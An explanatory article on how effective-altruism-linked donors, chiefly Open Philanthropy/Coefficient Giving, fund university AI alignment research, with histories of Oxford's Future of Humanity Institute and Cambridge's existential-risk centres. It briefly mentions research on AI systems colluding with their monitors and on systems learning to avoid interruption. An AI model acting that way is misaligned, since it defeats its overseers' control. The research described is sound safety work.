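# How effective altruism and wealthy donors became linked to university research on AI alignment

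## How private donors fund university research on AI alignment

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. A few private donors provided the initial money for much of this research at universities. Many of them have ties to effective altruism, a movement that took shape around 2010 and uses evidence and reasoning to decide how money and careers can do the most good.

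Alignment is one part of AI safety, the wider field of preventing harm from AI systems, and researchers disagree about what that field includes. AI ethics, which studies the harms and injustices of systems already in use, has developed largely separately, with its own conferences and to some extent its own donors. In 2017, for example, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman put $10 million into a fund for research on bias and accountability, according to Observer. Two concepts help explain why effective altruists took an interest in AI. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a central moral priority, and an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Longtermists usually give very high priority to reducing existential risks, and many regard advanced AI as one of the largest.

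### How AI became a cause

Effective altruism began with a focus on global poverty. An AFP report in The Standard traces its roots to 1972, when the philosopher Peter Singer argued that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save lives abroad, because distance makes no moral difference. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to found GiveWell, which analyses how much good charities do. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give at least a tenth of their income to fight global poverty.

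Effective altruism's concern about AI came from rationalism, an online movement that shared many members with it and had formed around the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces modern alignment research to his work and to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded about 25 years ago. (Transformer discloses that its primary funder is Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety research.) The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the worry in a 2003 paper with the thought experiment of an AI that pursues paperclips to the exclusion of everything else. Then MacAskill and other philosophers in effective altruism turned to the long-run future, longtermism became central to the movement, and donors began to support what had been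 the concern of a few writers.

Few other funders supported alignment research. Until quite recently, most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe", David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer. US federal agencies still have limited interest in funding it. A young researcher who wanted to study alignment at a university around 2015 therefore had few places to apply for funding.

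### The donors and who decides

By far the largest donors are Dustin Moskovitz, who made his fortune co-founding Facebook and the software company Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former newspaper reporter who has led their giving since 2011. In late 2025, Forbes India put his personal fortune at about $11 billion, with roughly $10 billion more already in the couple's foundation, Good Ventures. That year the couple also moved their stake in the AI company Anthropic into a non-profit vehicle. Good Ventures' *Our structure and leadership* lists three board members: Tuna as chair, Moskovitz as secretary and treasurer, and Divesh Makan of the investment firm ICONIQ Capital.

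Good Ventures never built a grantmaking staff. Tuna told Stanford PACS, Stanford's centre for the study of philanthropy, that the couple instead worked with GiveWell to create a separate project whose research other donors could use too. That project became Open Philanthropy, which has been independent since June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its staff look for and recommend grants, which Good Ventures and related accounts fund. The two organisations are less separate in practice than on paper. Tuna chairs both. Coefficient Giving's communications director wrote in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that for most of its history the organisation had worked mainly as "outsourced staff" for Good Ventures, and Open Philanthropy's *Governance* named the couple as the source of most of its grant money and of its running costs. But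 Tuna does not usually talk to grantees, Forbes India reports. She holds a weekly walking meeting on strategy with the chief executive, Alexander Berger, and leaves most individual grants to the staff.

Berger reported in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that other donors supplied over $200 million in 2025. But the two large pooled funds they helped start focus on lead poisoning and economic growth, so the AI money probably still comes mostly from Moskovitz and Tuna.

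Coefficient Giving (2025) chooses causes by three tests: how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little money others already give to it (neglectedness), and how much additional funding could achieve. A funder that seeks out neglected fields will often become their main funder, and university researchers in those fields will have no other source of money if it withdraws.

Jaan Tallinn, who made his money as a co-founder of the internet-telephone company Skype, finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where a group of recommenders evaluates applications. The fund made 89 grants worth about $35 million in 2025, according to an estimate in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest on the Effective Altruism Forum. Tallinn's stated priorities include legal and technical restraints on AI, such as speed limits, veto committees and off-switches.

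The Future of Life Institute is a charity that raises money from others and gives part of it away. Moskovitz and Tuna gave it $1 million about a decade ago, according to Forbes India, and Elon Musk supplied most of the money for its first grant competition in 2015. The institute's leadership decides how to spend such gifts, within any purpose the donor specified.

### Four routes into a university

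A donor can support a university group by making a gift, sponsoring a project, funding a person, or giving through an intermediary. The choice does much to determine who controls the research.

With a gift, the university receives money for a broad purpose, such as running a centre, and owes no particular result. The head of the group chooses the topics. The donor usually cannot take the money back once the university has accepted it, so the power to stop the work lies with the university, which employs the staff and controls the building. The donor can decline to give again. Universities like to announce large gifts, but the agreements mostly stay private. Berger describes much of Coefficient Giving's early AI funding as similar to this kind of gift, saying it went mainly to talent pipelines and young research centres and left them a lot of flexibility. The Center for Human-Compatible AI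 at Berkeley was one such centre.

A sponsored grant ties the money to a named project with a budget and an end date. The researcher writes the proposal, though the funder may have already chosen the subject. Open Philanthropy recommended $863,143 to Princeton for a project led by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, according to the funder's text as reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Princeton University — AI R&D Benchmark*. The project was to build a benchmark of how well AI systems do AI research, and was funded through a call for proposals on testing AI agents on consequential real-world tasks. Narayanan is a prominent sceptic of forecasts of AI catastrophe, so the call did not require agreement with the funder, though the call limited what kind of thing the project would measure. Sponsored agreements commonly allow the funder to stop paying if the project goes off course, and the university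 can also end the agreement. The public usually learns the recipient, the sum and a short description. Under the procedure in Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, the communications team drafted that description, the employee who had recommended the grant approved it, and the grantee sometimes saw it before publication.

Fellowships and scholarships fund individuals. The student and supervisor choose the topic together, but the funder has already chosen the student, and that choice can largely determine the topic. In 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended about $159,000 over two years for two AI researchers' degrees. The grant was part of an effort to support "value-aligned and qualified early-career researchers", as quoted in Longterm Wiki's *AI Scholarships — Scholarship Support (2018)*. In effective altruism, "value-aligned" generally means sharing the movement's aims.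 A university department awarding its own scholarships would look at applicants' qualifications but would not normally ask whether they share those aims. If the funder ends the stipend, the student has to find another to continue.

The last route is through an intermediary, a charity that takes donors' money and spends it for a university group or passes it on. FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, used a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy to fund academics and independent researchers, according to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking*. One recipient was Nicholas Tomlin at UC Berkeley, for work on explaining the decisions of AI systems that outplay humans at games such as chess and Go. FAR.AI said that it could consider only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record. The intermediary can refuse to fund a project, and the original donor can stop funding the intermediary. Tracing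 the money requires both organisations' lists of grants, since the original donor's list may show only a payment to FAR.AI.

Even when funding takes a direct route, the named payer may not be the donor. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* tells grantees that it typically recommends grants to its donor-advised funds at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The charity legally owns the money, and the donor advises on where it goes. Such accounts can completely hide who receives a donor's money. Observer reports that the foundation of Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and his wife Lori sent about $82 million to one in 2024, and public filings do not reveal the final recipients. Coefficient Giving discloses more, publishing many of its grants, with exceptions where publication could endanger someone. But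 it is less open than it once was. In 2014 it published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, a practice it says "didn't scale well". Since it changed its name, each of its funds has shown a set of featured grants in place of one central database.

### One investigator or a panel of peers

At Coefficient Giving, an employee called a grant investigator examines each possible grant and recommends it. In its earlier years, when it was called Open Philanthropy, the organisation had no standard application form and rarely asked for formal proposals. The investigator would start with a one-hour call and might later request a description of a few pages. For a large or complex grant, the investigator may have to write up first impressions for a manager or another senior colleague, who must agree before the full investigation begins. Coefficient Giving has since shortened this process.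 According to its September 2026 post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. The post's extreme example is a $10 million grant, approved 12 days after the first conversation, to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

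Federal agencies in the United States rely on peer review, in which outside scientific experts judge the merit of a written proposal as a contribution to their discipline. A grant investigator at Coefficient Giving asks whether the proposal serves the funder's goal. For goals that nobody can measure grant by grant, such as lowering the chance of a global catastrophe, Coefficient Giving says it relies more on ranking and qualitative comparison, which in practice means the judgement of a few people.

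Peer review also has critics, some of them in government. Higher Ed Dive reports that a White House memo of July 2026 told agencies to try alternatives, and that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, recommended a "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer rescue a proposal that the others would reject. Leaders of two unions that represent academics replied that research priorities need rigorous peer review and scientific expertise, free of political ideology and any administration's preferences. An investigator at a private foundation has roughly the same power over every grant as a reviewer with a golden ticket.

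For alignment, the case for letting an investigator choose grants is mostly historical. A panel drawn from a discipline that thought the subject fringe would probably have rejected an alignment proposal. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared her colleagues' suspicion to what people feel toward "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". An investigator who already took the problem seriously could fund the proposal anyway. The objection is that the proposal then didn't have to convince anyone who doubted the subject. Coefficient Giving acknowledges in its conflict-of-interest policy that many of its staff have close personal ties to organisations and communities that its grants benefit, and the policy sets rules for handling those ties. Peer reviewers also have friends and rivals among applicants, but a panel usually includes several people from different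 institutions, and an applicant rejected by one agency can often try another.

Open calls narrow the gap somewhat, since anyone can apply, including researchers outside the movement. In one call on AI, reposted by the grants-search company Granted AI, Coefficient Giving told applicants that familiarity with the perspective behind its AI grantmaking would likely improve their odds, but that it expected many strong applicants to disagree with most of its staff.

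### What the university keeps

Universities charge sponsors for indirect costs, also called overhead, which are shared expenses such as laboratories, libraries, utilities and accounting. UC Davis' *Understanding Indirect (Facilities and Administration) Costs and Addressing Common Myths* explains that each university negotiates its rate with the federal government. The rate averaged 58% in 2024 among institutions with funding from the National Institutes of Health, according to a working paper cited by Higher Ed Dive. Private funders often pay much less. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* sets a maximum of 10% for universities.

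The percentage applies to direct costs, the money spent on the research itself, and not to the whole grant. A $110 grant with $10 of overhead fits Coefficient Giving's limit exactly, because $10 is 10% of the remaining $100. A $100 grant with $10 of overhead breaks it, because $10 is about 11% of $90. In general:

direct costs = total grant / (1 + overhead rate)

For a grant of $1 million the formula gives these amounts:

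| Overhead rate | For research | For the university's shared costs |
|---|---|---|
| 58% (average negotiated federal rate) | $632,911 | $367,089 |
| 15% | $869,565 | $130,435 |
| 10% (Coefficient Giving's maximum) | $909,091 | $90,909 |

At these rates, a federal agency would have to spend about $1.44 million to fund as much research as Coefficient Giving funds with $1 million. The real difference is a little smaller, because federal overhead rates don't apply to some spending, such as equipment and tuition, so less of a federal grant goes to overhead than the table shows.

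When a donor declines to pay the shared costs, the university has to cover them. If the true cost were 58%, the university in this example would have to find about $436,000 elsewhere. The real gap is probably smaller for an alignment group, since desks and rented computing power cost less to house than a chemistry laboratory. Still, Harvard University objected in a 2013 policy that grants which don't cover their share force it to divert money from other work. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences now wants foundations to pay at least 15% on everything except capital equipment. A $1 million grant at Coefficient Giving's limit would fall about $45,000 short if it included no capital equipment. Harvard FAS's *Indirect Costs* allows the group to make up the difference, for instance by charging part of a professor's salary to the grant.

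NIH (2025) reported that 67 of 72 universities in a sample would accept research grants with no overhead, while only three, including Michigan and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, refused anything below their federal rate. NIH was then arguing for a 15% cap on its own overhead payments, which judges later blocked, so it had reason to stress how little universities would accept. Even so, the figures suggest that a 10% limit on overhead seldom stops a grant, though it gives administrators a reason to value the money less than their researchers do.

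### How much money there is

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August of that year alone. Field-building means trying to create or enlarge a research field through centres, fellowships, courses and events. Funding for technical AI safety research alone, the category closest to alignment, grew from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants.

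Other counts differ. In late 2025, Transformer reported more than $205 million since January 2024 for groups "navigating transformative AI", which is the name of Coefficient Giving's main AI fund. In 2026, the *AI safety funder bulletin* used the funder's public lists, included a second fund, and counted about $400 million for 2025 alone. Delay probably explains part of the difference, since Open Philanthropy acknowledged that a backlog sometimes held up its grant pages. The bulletin could not determine how much went to grants that were never listed.

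The bulletin's estimates for some of the other funders show how far ahead Coefficient Giving is:

| Funder | Source of the money | AI safety grants, 2025 | Expected, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donors whom it advises | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million |
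| Schmidt Sciences | Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |

Some money appears in more than one funder's figures, because funders also give to one another.

These totals don't separate universities from other recipients, so the universities' share is unknown. The grants Coefficient Giving highlighted in September 2026 suggest that it is now small. Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution, a new non-profit for alignment research; more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a technical laboratory; and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. None of the three is a university, and the grant to Resolution alone would pay for about 185 projects the size of Princeton's. By March 2026, faculty at Ohio State University had received just over $800,000 from Coefficient Giving for research on subjects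 such as AI systems that collude with the software meant to monitor them. That is a very small part of the funder's budget, though it can support a professor's group for a few years.

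## The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, 2005 to 2024

The Future of Humanity Institute was a research group in Oxford University's Faculty of Philosophy that studied threats to humanity's survival, including AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 with three years of funding, and it ran until 2024. It still had enough donors when it closed. In 2018 it had received what was then the largest donation in the faculty's history, much of which it never managed to spend.

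The fullest account is the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, by Anders Sandberg (2024). Sandberg joined in 2006 and stayed to the end, and he warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a book chapter by the journalist Tom Ough (2025), draws on interviews with many former staff and is hosted on Bostrom's website. Oxford has said very little in public, so the faculty's side is mostly missing.

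### A three-year project

The institute's first money came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur and futurist who gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in its history. Bostrom, a postdoctoral fellow in the philosophy faculty at the time, heard that Martin wanted to fund research on the future and made his case to the university's development office. Most of the gift went to other work, but Bostrom got enough to pay a few people for three years.

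Bostrom hired three researchers. They had to keep looking for money, and their funding influenced what they studied. A European Union project on the ethics of human enhancement, for example, was a main focus from 2006 to 2008. The group had published 40 journal papers by July 2007, though Sandberg concedes that it may have done a fair amount of this work to satisfy grants. Hiring was also constrained, because appointment panels included faculty from outside the institute and a candidate's work had to make sense to them.

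AI became one of the institute's main subjects a few years later. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. The institute hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 as technical AI safety researchers. Armstrong and a colleague studied how to design a learning system that people can interrupt without teaching it to avoid interruption. Owain Evans and others tried having a person watch a system while it learns and block its disastrous actions. Evans and two junior researchers later built a test of whether AI models give truthful answers, and Ough reports that major developers still use it.

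The earliest Open Philanthropy grant to the institute in Good Ventures' list dates from September 2016, about five years after the institute hired Armstrong. The donor therefore gave a group that already worked on AI the money to grow, and did not turn the institute towards the subject.

### Who paid, and for what

Most of the amounts below come from Sandberg. The 2020 and 2021 amounts combine entries in Open Philanthropy's list of grants with an entry reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute*.

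| Years | Donor | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | James Martin, through the Oxford school he funded | £1.3 million | Starting and running the institute |
| 2012–2014 | The same school | £1.2 million | Research on long-range technological change |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9 million | Research on risk in the insurance industry |
| Before 2016 | A few individuals | £760,000 | Donations |
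| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1.8 million | Research on AI safety |
| After 2014 | European Research Council | €2 million | Research on decisions under deep uncertainty |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million | General support |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | Up to £13.4 million | AI, biosecurity and humanity's long-term prospects |
| 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $2.5 million | Doctoral students and research scholars |
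| 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $3.5 million | Research scholars and administration |

Until 2016 most of the institute's money came from Oxford. Sandberg attributes 60% of its funding in those years to Martin's school, 20% to Amlin and 20% to private donors. These shares already add up to 100%, so they must leave out the European grants and the Future of Life Institute's money. The amounts behind his percentages total a little over £4 million in eleven years. Open Philanthropy's 2018 award was about three times as large and covered only three years. By July 2022 Open Philanthropy's grants to the institute totalled more than $20 million, according to EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute*, while Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund had given nearly $250,000.

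When the institute closed, 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down* listed Elon Musk first among the institute's funders. But his contribution was fairly small, and it seems to have come through the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition, for which he supplied most of the money.

The donors differed in how much they asked for in return. Amlin wanted to know whether insurers' reliance on the same few computer models of catastrophes could make them all fail together. The institute did the work and then handed the subject on because it was "not a natural fit", Sandberg writes. He describes Open Philanthropy's money as unrestricted and says it let the institute expand however seemed most useful. Good Ventures, however, listed specific uses for the largest parts of the 2018 award: a training programme under the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, staff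 for biosecurity research, and staff for a programme on the governance of AI. The institute wanted all three anyway. By Sandberg's account, the conventional funders pulled the institute further from its own interests than the effective altruist donor did, as one would expect if the donor had picked the institute because they shared those interests.

Open Philanthropy and the institute also had personal ties. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* names Nick Beckstead as the grant investigator for the 2018 award. Beckstead co-wrote one report with Bostrom and another with Sandberg in 2014, and the institute's closing website lists a 2015 paper of his among its key papers. He knew the institute's work as few outsiders could, but he was also judging former co-authors. For two grants in 2020, Open Philanthropy named the Committee for Effective Altruism Support as the investigator,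 rather than an individual.

### Ties to effective altruism

Toby Ord, one of Bostrom's early hires, started Giving What We Can with William MacAskill in 2009 and stayed at the institute until it closed. The institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, jointly ran the Global Priorities Project, which studied how governments should rank policies and handle dangerous new technologies. LessWrong, the main online forum of the rationalist movement, grew out of Overcoming Bias, a blog the institute helped start in 2006.

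The two groups also shared arguments. Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" starts from the utilitarian view that a future person's wellbeing counts as much as anyone's. It argues that so many people could live in the far future that protecting their chance to exist matters more than reaching that future sooner. MacAskill and the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves later cited the paper in their case for longtermism. Sandberg says the institute, in turn, learned from effective altruism to choose topics by asking where its work would make a difference that nobody else's would.

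In 2021 the institute moved to Trajan House, on the edge of Oxford, which it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar charities. University regulations barred the institute's staff from using the building's nap room. Ough suspects that the move made sense intellectually but did not help the institute's relations with the university.

The Future of Humanity Institute's role in creating effective altruism is much less clear than its influence on the movement's later turn to existential risk. The institute lists the movement among the ideas it helped to start, but Sandberg gives most of the credit to Ord and MacAskill, who drew on existing work in ethics and economics. The movement also focused first on global poverty, which the institute hardly studied.

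### The Centre for the Governance of AI

In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe joined the institute to set up a programme on AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions and agreements that could make the development of AI go well. He argued that even if alignment researchers learned to build safe systems, companies and governments might not build or use them safely. In 2018 the programme published a research agenda, and one of its researchers, Jeffrey Ding, published a study of China's AI industry that challenged several common beliefs about its competition with the United States. Another group proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would commit in advance to share any enormous profits.

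The programme became the institute's largest team, and some of the 2018 award was meant to help it keep and recruit staff. In 2021 it left Oxford and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg says it left to escape bureaucratic restrictions imposed by the philosophy faculty's administration. His explanation fits the dates, since the faculty had frozen the institute's hiring the year before. However, he was not on the team, and he had his own quarrel with the faculty.

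Independence let the centre recruit whom it liked and take grants directly, but it lost its formal place at Oxford. The rest of the institute also discussed leaving, according to Ough, but staff were reluctant to give up their association with the university. Cotton-Barratt later described the institute as having borrowed prestige from Oxford, to be repaid with interest in the long run.

### From the freeze to the closure

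Just before the pandemic, the institute had about 40 staff, who filled its old offices. Ough writes that it had outgrown the faculty that housed it, but it still needed the faculty to approve appointments and process its money. After a funder and the university had both approved one small grant, an administrator, Carrick Flynn, had to read and write 308 emails to get the money into the institute's account. The institute also found it nearly impossible to hire senior researchers from disciplines other than philosophy. During the pandemic, a donor offered to pay to extend a successful Covid forecasting project worldwide. The plan required outside software engineers, but the university found the grant too difficult to accept, and the project was never extended.

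The faculty, for its part, complained that staff used Gmail instead of Outlook and travelled without filing risk assessments. Former employees told Ough that relations worsened after a new faculty chair arrived in 2018. The chair declined to comment.

In late 2020 the faculty stopped the institute from hiring and raising money. The faculty occasionally agreed to exceptions, but the institute could no longer replace most of the people who left. The freeze also threatened part of the 2018 award, because Open Philanthropy had committed about $12.3 million outright and made the rest conditional on successful hiring. Sandberg doesn't say how much money was left at the end or what became of it.

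Donors kept trying to help. In 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended another $3.1 million for research scholars, and that November it added $400,000 for the institute's administrative and operating costs. It sent the $400,000 through a charity, Effective Ventures Foundation UK, and so at least part of the way around the university. (Some other university groups get similar help from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that can hire people for them.)

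The institute also asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. According to staff, the request was badly received. Open Philanthropy had little leverage. It could refuse to give the institute more money, but the faculty had already told the institute to stop asking for it.

Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021. In a letter to Bostrom, which he shared with staff and some allies, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with the university. Someone else passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom thought it was well meant but told Ough that it had set the institute back about a year administratively. By June 2022, when the senior operations manager Tanya Singh left, staff numbers had fallen to their 2017 level. The faculty covered a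 fraction of her hours with a part-time administrator.

In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologized for an email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996, after learning that Émile P. Torres, a critic of longtermism, had found it and would probably publish it. In the email he had written that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and had used a racial slur while describing how others would take such a statement. Bostrom called the email disgusting and repudiated it. But he wrote that whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups was outside his expertise, and some of his staff disapproved of the apology. The university suspended him and forbade him to contact his colleagues while it investigated him. In August 2023 it wrote to him, in a letter quoted by Ough, that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. He then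 returned to his post.

To solve the institute's problems, senior staff had considered hiring a chief executive to run it while Bostrom directed the research, joining one of Oxford's colleges, and moving to the physics faculty. None of these plans went ahead. In late 2023 the philosophy faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who needed Hammond's computer back. The institute closed on 16 April.

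The institute's employment policy had made it easier to close, because the faculty could let researchers' contracts run out without dismissing anyone. Bostrom gave researchers contracts of two or three years because Oxford found it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, and only about 30% received an extension. Sandberg still recommends the practice, which he says let the institute take a chance on unusual people. The philosopher Richard Chappell objected that it also kept out established academics, who would never leave a permanent post for a temporary one.

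### Explanations and conjectures

Oxford said publicly that it regularly considers how best to organise its research and had decided to close the institute after doing so. It praised the institute's contribution and expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue the work. Bostrom says he was told the reason was that the university lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

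Sandberg blames "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", but he also admits that the institute made mistakes. He writes that it put too little effort into university politics, made serious missteps in communicating with other parts of the university because it misjudged how people would take its messages, and kept an informal structure for too long as it grew. These admissions carry some weight because Sandberg had reason to blame only the faculty.

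Other former staff disagreed about how to divide the blame when Pablo (2024) posted the report on the Effective Altruism Forum. Flynn, who had dealt with those 308 emails, wrote that the institute "died because Oxford killed it". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh thought Bostrom's poor handling of the faculty was probably the largest single cause. Ó hÉigeartaigh had joined as an administrator in 2011 and worked there for four years, during which he also helped found the institute's counterpart at Cambridge. He had managed to repair some relationships with the faculty for a time, which suggests the breakdown was avoidable, at least early on.

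These accounts agree that the institute had money and applicants, that the faculty couldn't or wouldn't process them as fast as the institute wanted, and that the institute's leaders neglected the people whose consent they needed. The two sides also valued different things. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Carla Cremer, a former research scholar who later co-wrote a critique of the field with Luke Kemp, thought that much of the research was poor. If some of the faculty's philosophers agreed with her, they would have seen little reason to put up with the administrative trouble, but nobody from the faculty has publicly said that the research was poor.

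Several other explanations are conjecture. One former member wondered whether philosophers envied the institute's fame, and a former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism suspected a personal grudge. Staff also believed that the philosophy faculty had sabotaged the move to physics. Ough reports these suspicions without documents to confirm them.

The freeze began more than two years before anyone outside the old mailing list was discussing the email, so the email cannot explain it. It is less certain whether the email influenced the decision on contracts. Bostrom says he asked the university and was told that it had played no part. But the decision came only a few months after his suspension ended, and the scandal can't have made a struggling institute easier to defend.

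### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute opened at Oxford in 2018 and, like Bostrom's institute, had to deal with the Faculty of Philosophy. It used philosophy, economics and psychology to study how to do the most good with limited resources. Its two main subjects were longtermism and how to choose between causes in general. It did not do technical research on AI alignment, though the value it placed on the long-run future is a premise of much of the case for funding such research.

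The Global Priorities Institute had similar funders. EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute* reports a starting grant of £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private philanthropists. According to Longterm Wiki's *Global Priorities Institute*, another Open Philanthropy grant of about £2.4 million was to be paid over five years through the charity Americans for Oxford. Open Philanthropy recommended a further £2,065,000 in February 2023 and £2,395,000 that October, both for operating costs. Beckstead was again a grant investigator, and the institute employed MacAskill.

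Part of the October money went through Oxford University, at about the time the philosophy faculty was deciding not to renew the contracts at Bostrom's institute. Oxford was evidently still willing to take Open Philanthropy's money for an institute with close ties to effective altruism. This counts against the theory that the faculty closed the Future of Humanity Institute out of dislike for the movement or its main donor.

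The way the two institutes worked probably mattered more. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Eva Vivalt recounts how her predecessor, founding director Hilary Greaves, built up a community of academic philosophers and economists around the institute's questions. Its researchers published widely in peer-reviewed journals. The institute said it favoured projects that ordinary academic research was unlikely to produce, so its agenda was unconventional too, but a philosophy faculty could judge the results by its usual standards. It also wasn't known for wanting to hire software engineers quickly. With only two institutes to compare, it's impossible to tell which of these differences mattered most.

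Even so, the Global Priorities Institute closed in 2025 after only seven years, according to its *History of GPI*. The closure alone doesn't show whether the university, the donors or the staff wanted the institute to end, so it is weak evidence about Oxford's attitude. But it means that neither of the Oxford institutes that Open Philanthropy had supported heavily became a permanent part of the university.

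Within four months of closing Bostrom's institute, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, with an entirely new staff. Ord and MacAskill now work at Forethought, a non-profit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI. It is based in Oxford but is not affiliated with the university.

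## A donor as co-founder: Jaan Tallinn and Cambridge

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge studies dangers to humanity's survival, including AI, engineered diseases and climate change. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, founded it in 2012. Tallinn, a donor, was involved from the start, whereas the academic who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute went looking for donors. According to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026), TIME magazine highlighted Tallinn's role in founding and funding the centre.

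### How the centre began

Tallinn became worried about AI after reading Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays. In 2011 he shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Price while both were attending a conference on the nature of time. Price wrote in a 2013 essay for the New York Times that Tallinn had told him during the ride that, in his pessimistic moments, he thought an AI accident was more likely to kill him than cancer or heart disease. Price was about to take up a chair in philosophy at Cambridge. He introduced Tallinn to Rees, a former president of the Royal Society whose 2003 book *Our Final Century* gave civilisation roughly even odds of surviving to 2100.

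Price and Rees had more standing at Cambridge than Nick Bostrom had at Oxford, where he was a postdoctoral fellow when he founded the institute. Their standing probably made it easier for Cambridge to accept an unusual subject. The Cambridge centre has outlasted the Oxford institute.

Tallinn provided seed money, but the centre needed other donors before it could employ many researchers. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, which draws on the fortune of the investor John Templeton, supported the centre's first large research programme, on managing extreme technological risks. It has no particular connection to effective altruism. The centre therefore had a more mixed group of early backers than the Oxford institute did after 2017, when Open Philanthropy became by far the institute's largest donor.

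Formally, the centre belongs to the university, which employs its researchers. It started inside Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities, which hosts interdisciplinary work, and in 2023 it became part of a new Institute for Technology and Humanity. Price was the centre's first academic director, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had been an administrator at the Oxford institute, became executive director. The outside advisers included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bostrom, but such advisers do not appoint staff or control budgets. Tallinn could help define the centre's purpose at the start, but after that he had to work through the academics who ran it or decline to give again.

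The centre's work on AI has mostly concerned governance and misuse, with little technical research on alignment. In 2018 researchers from the centre and the Oxford institute were among the 26 people who wrote "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", which examined how AI could make cyberattacks, physical attacks and political manipulation cheaper. In 2020 Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield of the centre helped write "Toward Trustworthy AI Development", which proposed ways for outsiders to check AI companies' claims about safety, such as independent audits and rewards for people who find flaws. Belfield was also a lead author of a 2024 paper on computing power, which argued that governments could regulate AI through advanced chips because the chips are easy to count and only a few companies make them.

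Tallinn's main concern is AI, but the centre has also studied other risks. For example, Lara Mani and two colleagues there studied how moderate volcanic eruptions could cause a global disaster by cutting shipping routes and undersea cables.

### The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened at Cambridge in 2016 with £10 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, which was established under the will of the soap manufacturer William Lever and funds research in every discipline. The trust had no programme on AI. It held a competition in which universities proposed new centres on subjects of their own choosing, and the Cambridge academics chose AI. Other winners planned to study forensic science at Dundee and climate change at Sheffield.

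Some of those academics came from Tallinn's centre, which had developed the proposal. Price also became academic director of the Leverhulme Centre, and the philosopher Stephen Cave became its executive director. The plan was to set the worries about advanced AI in a broader context. Researchers at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley were partners.

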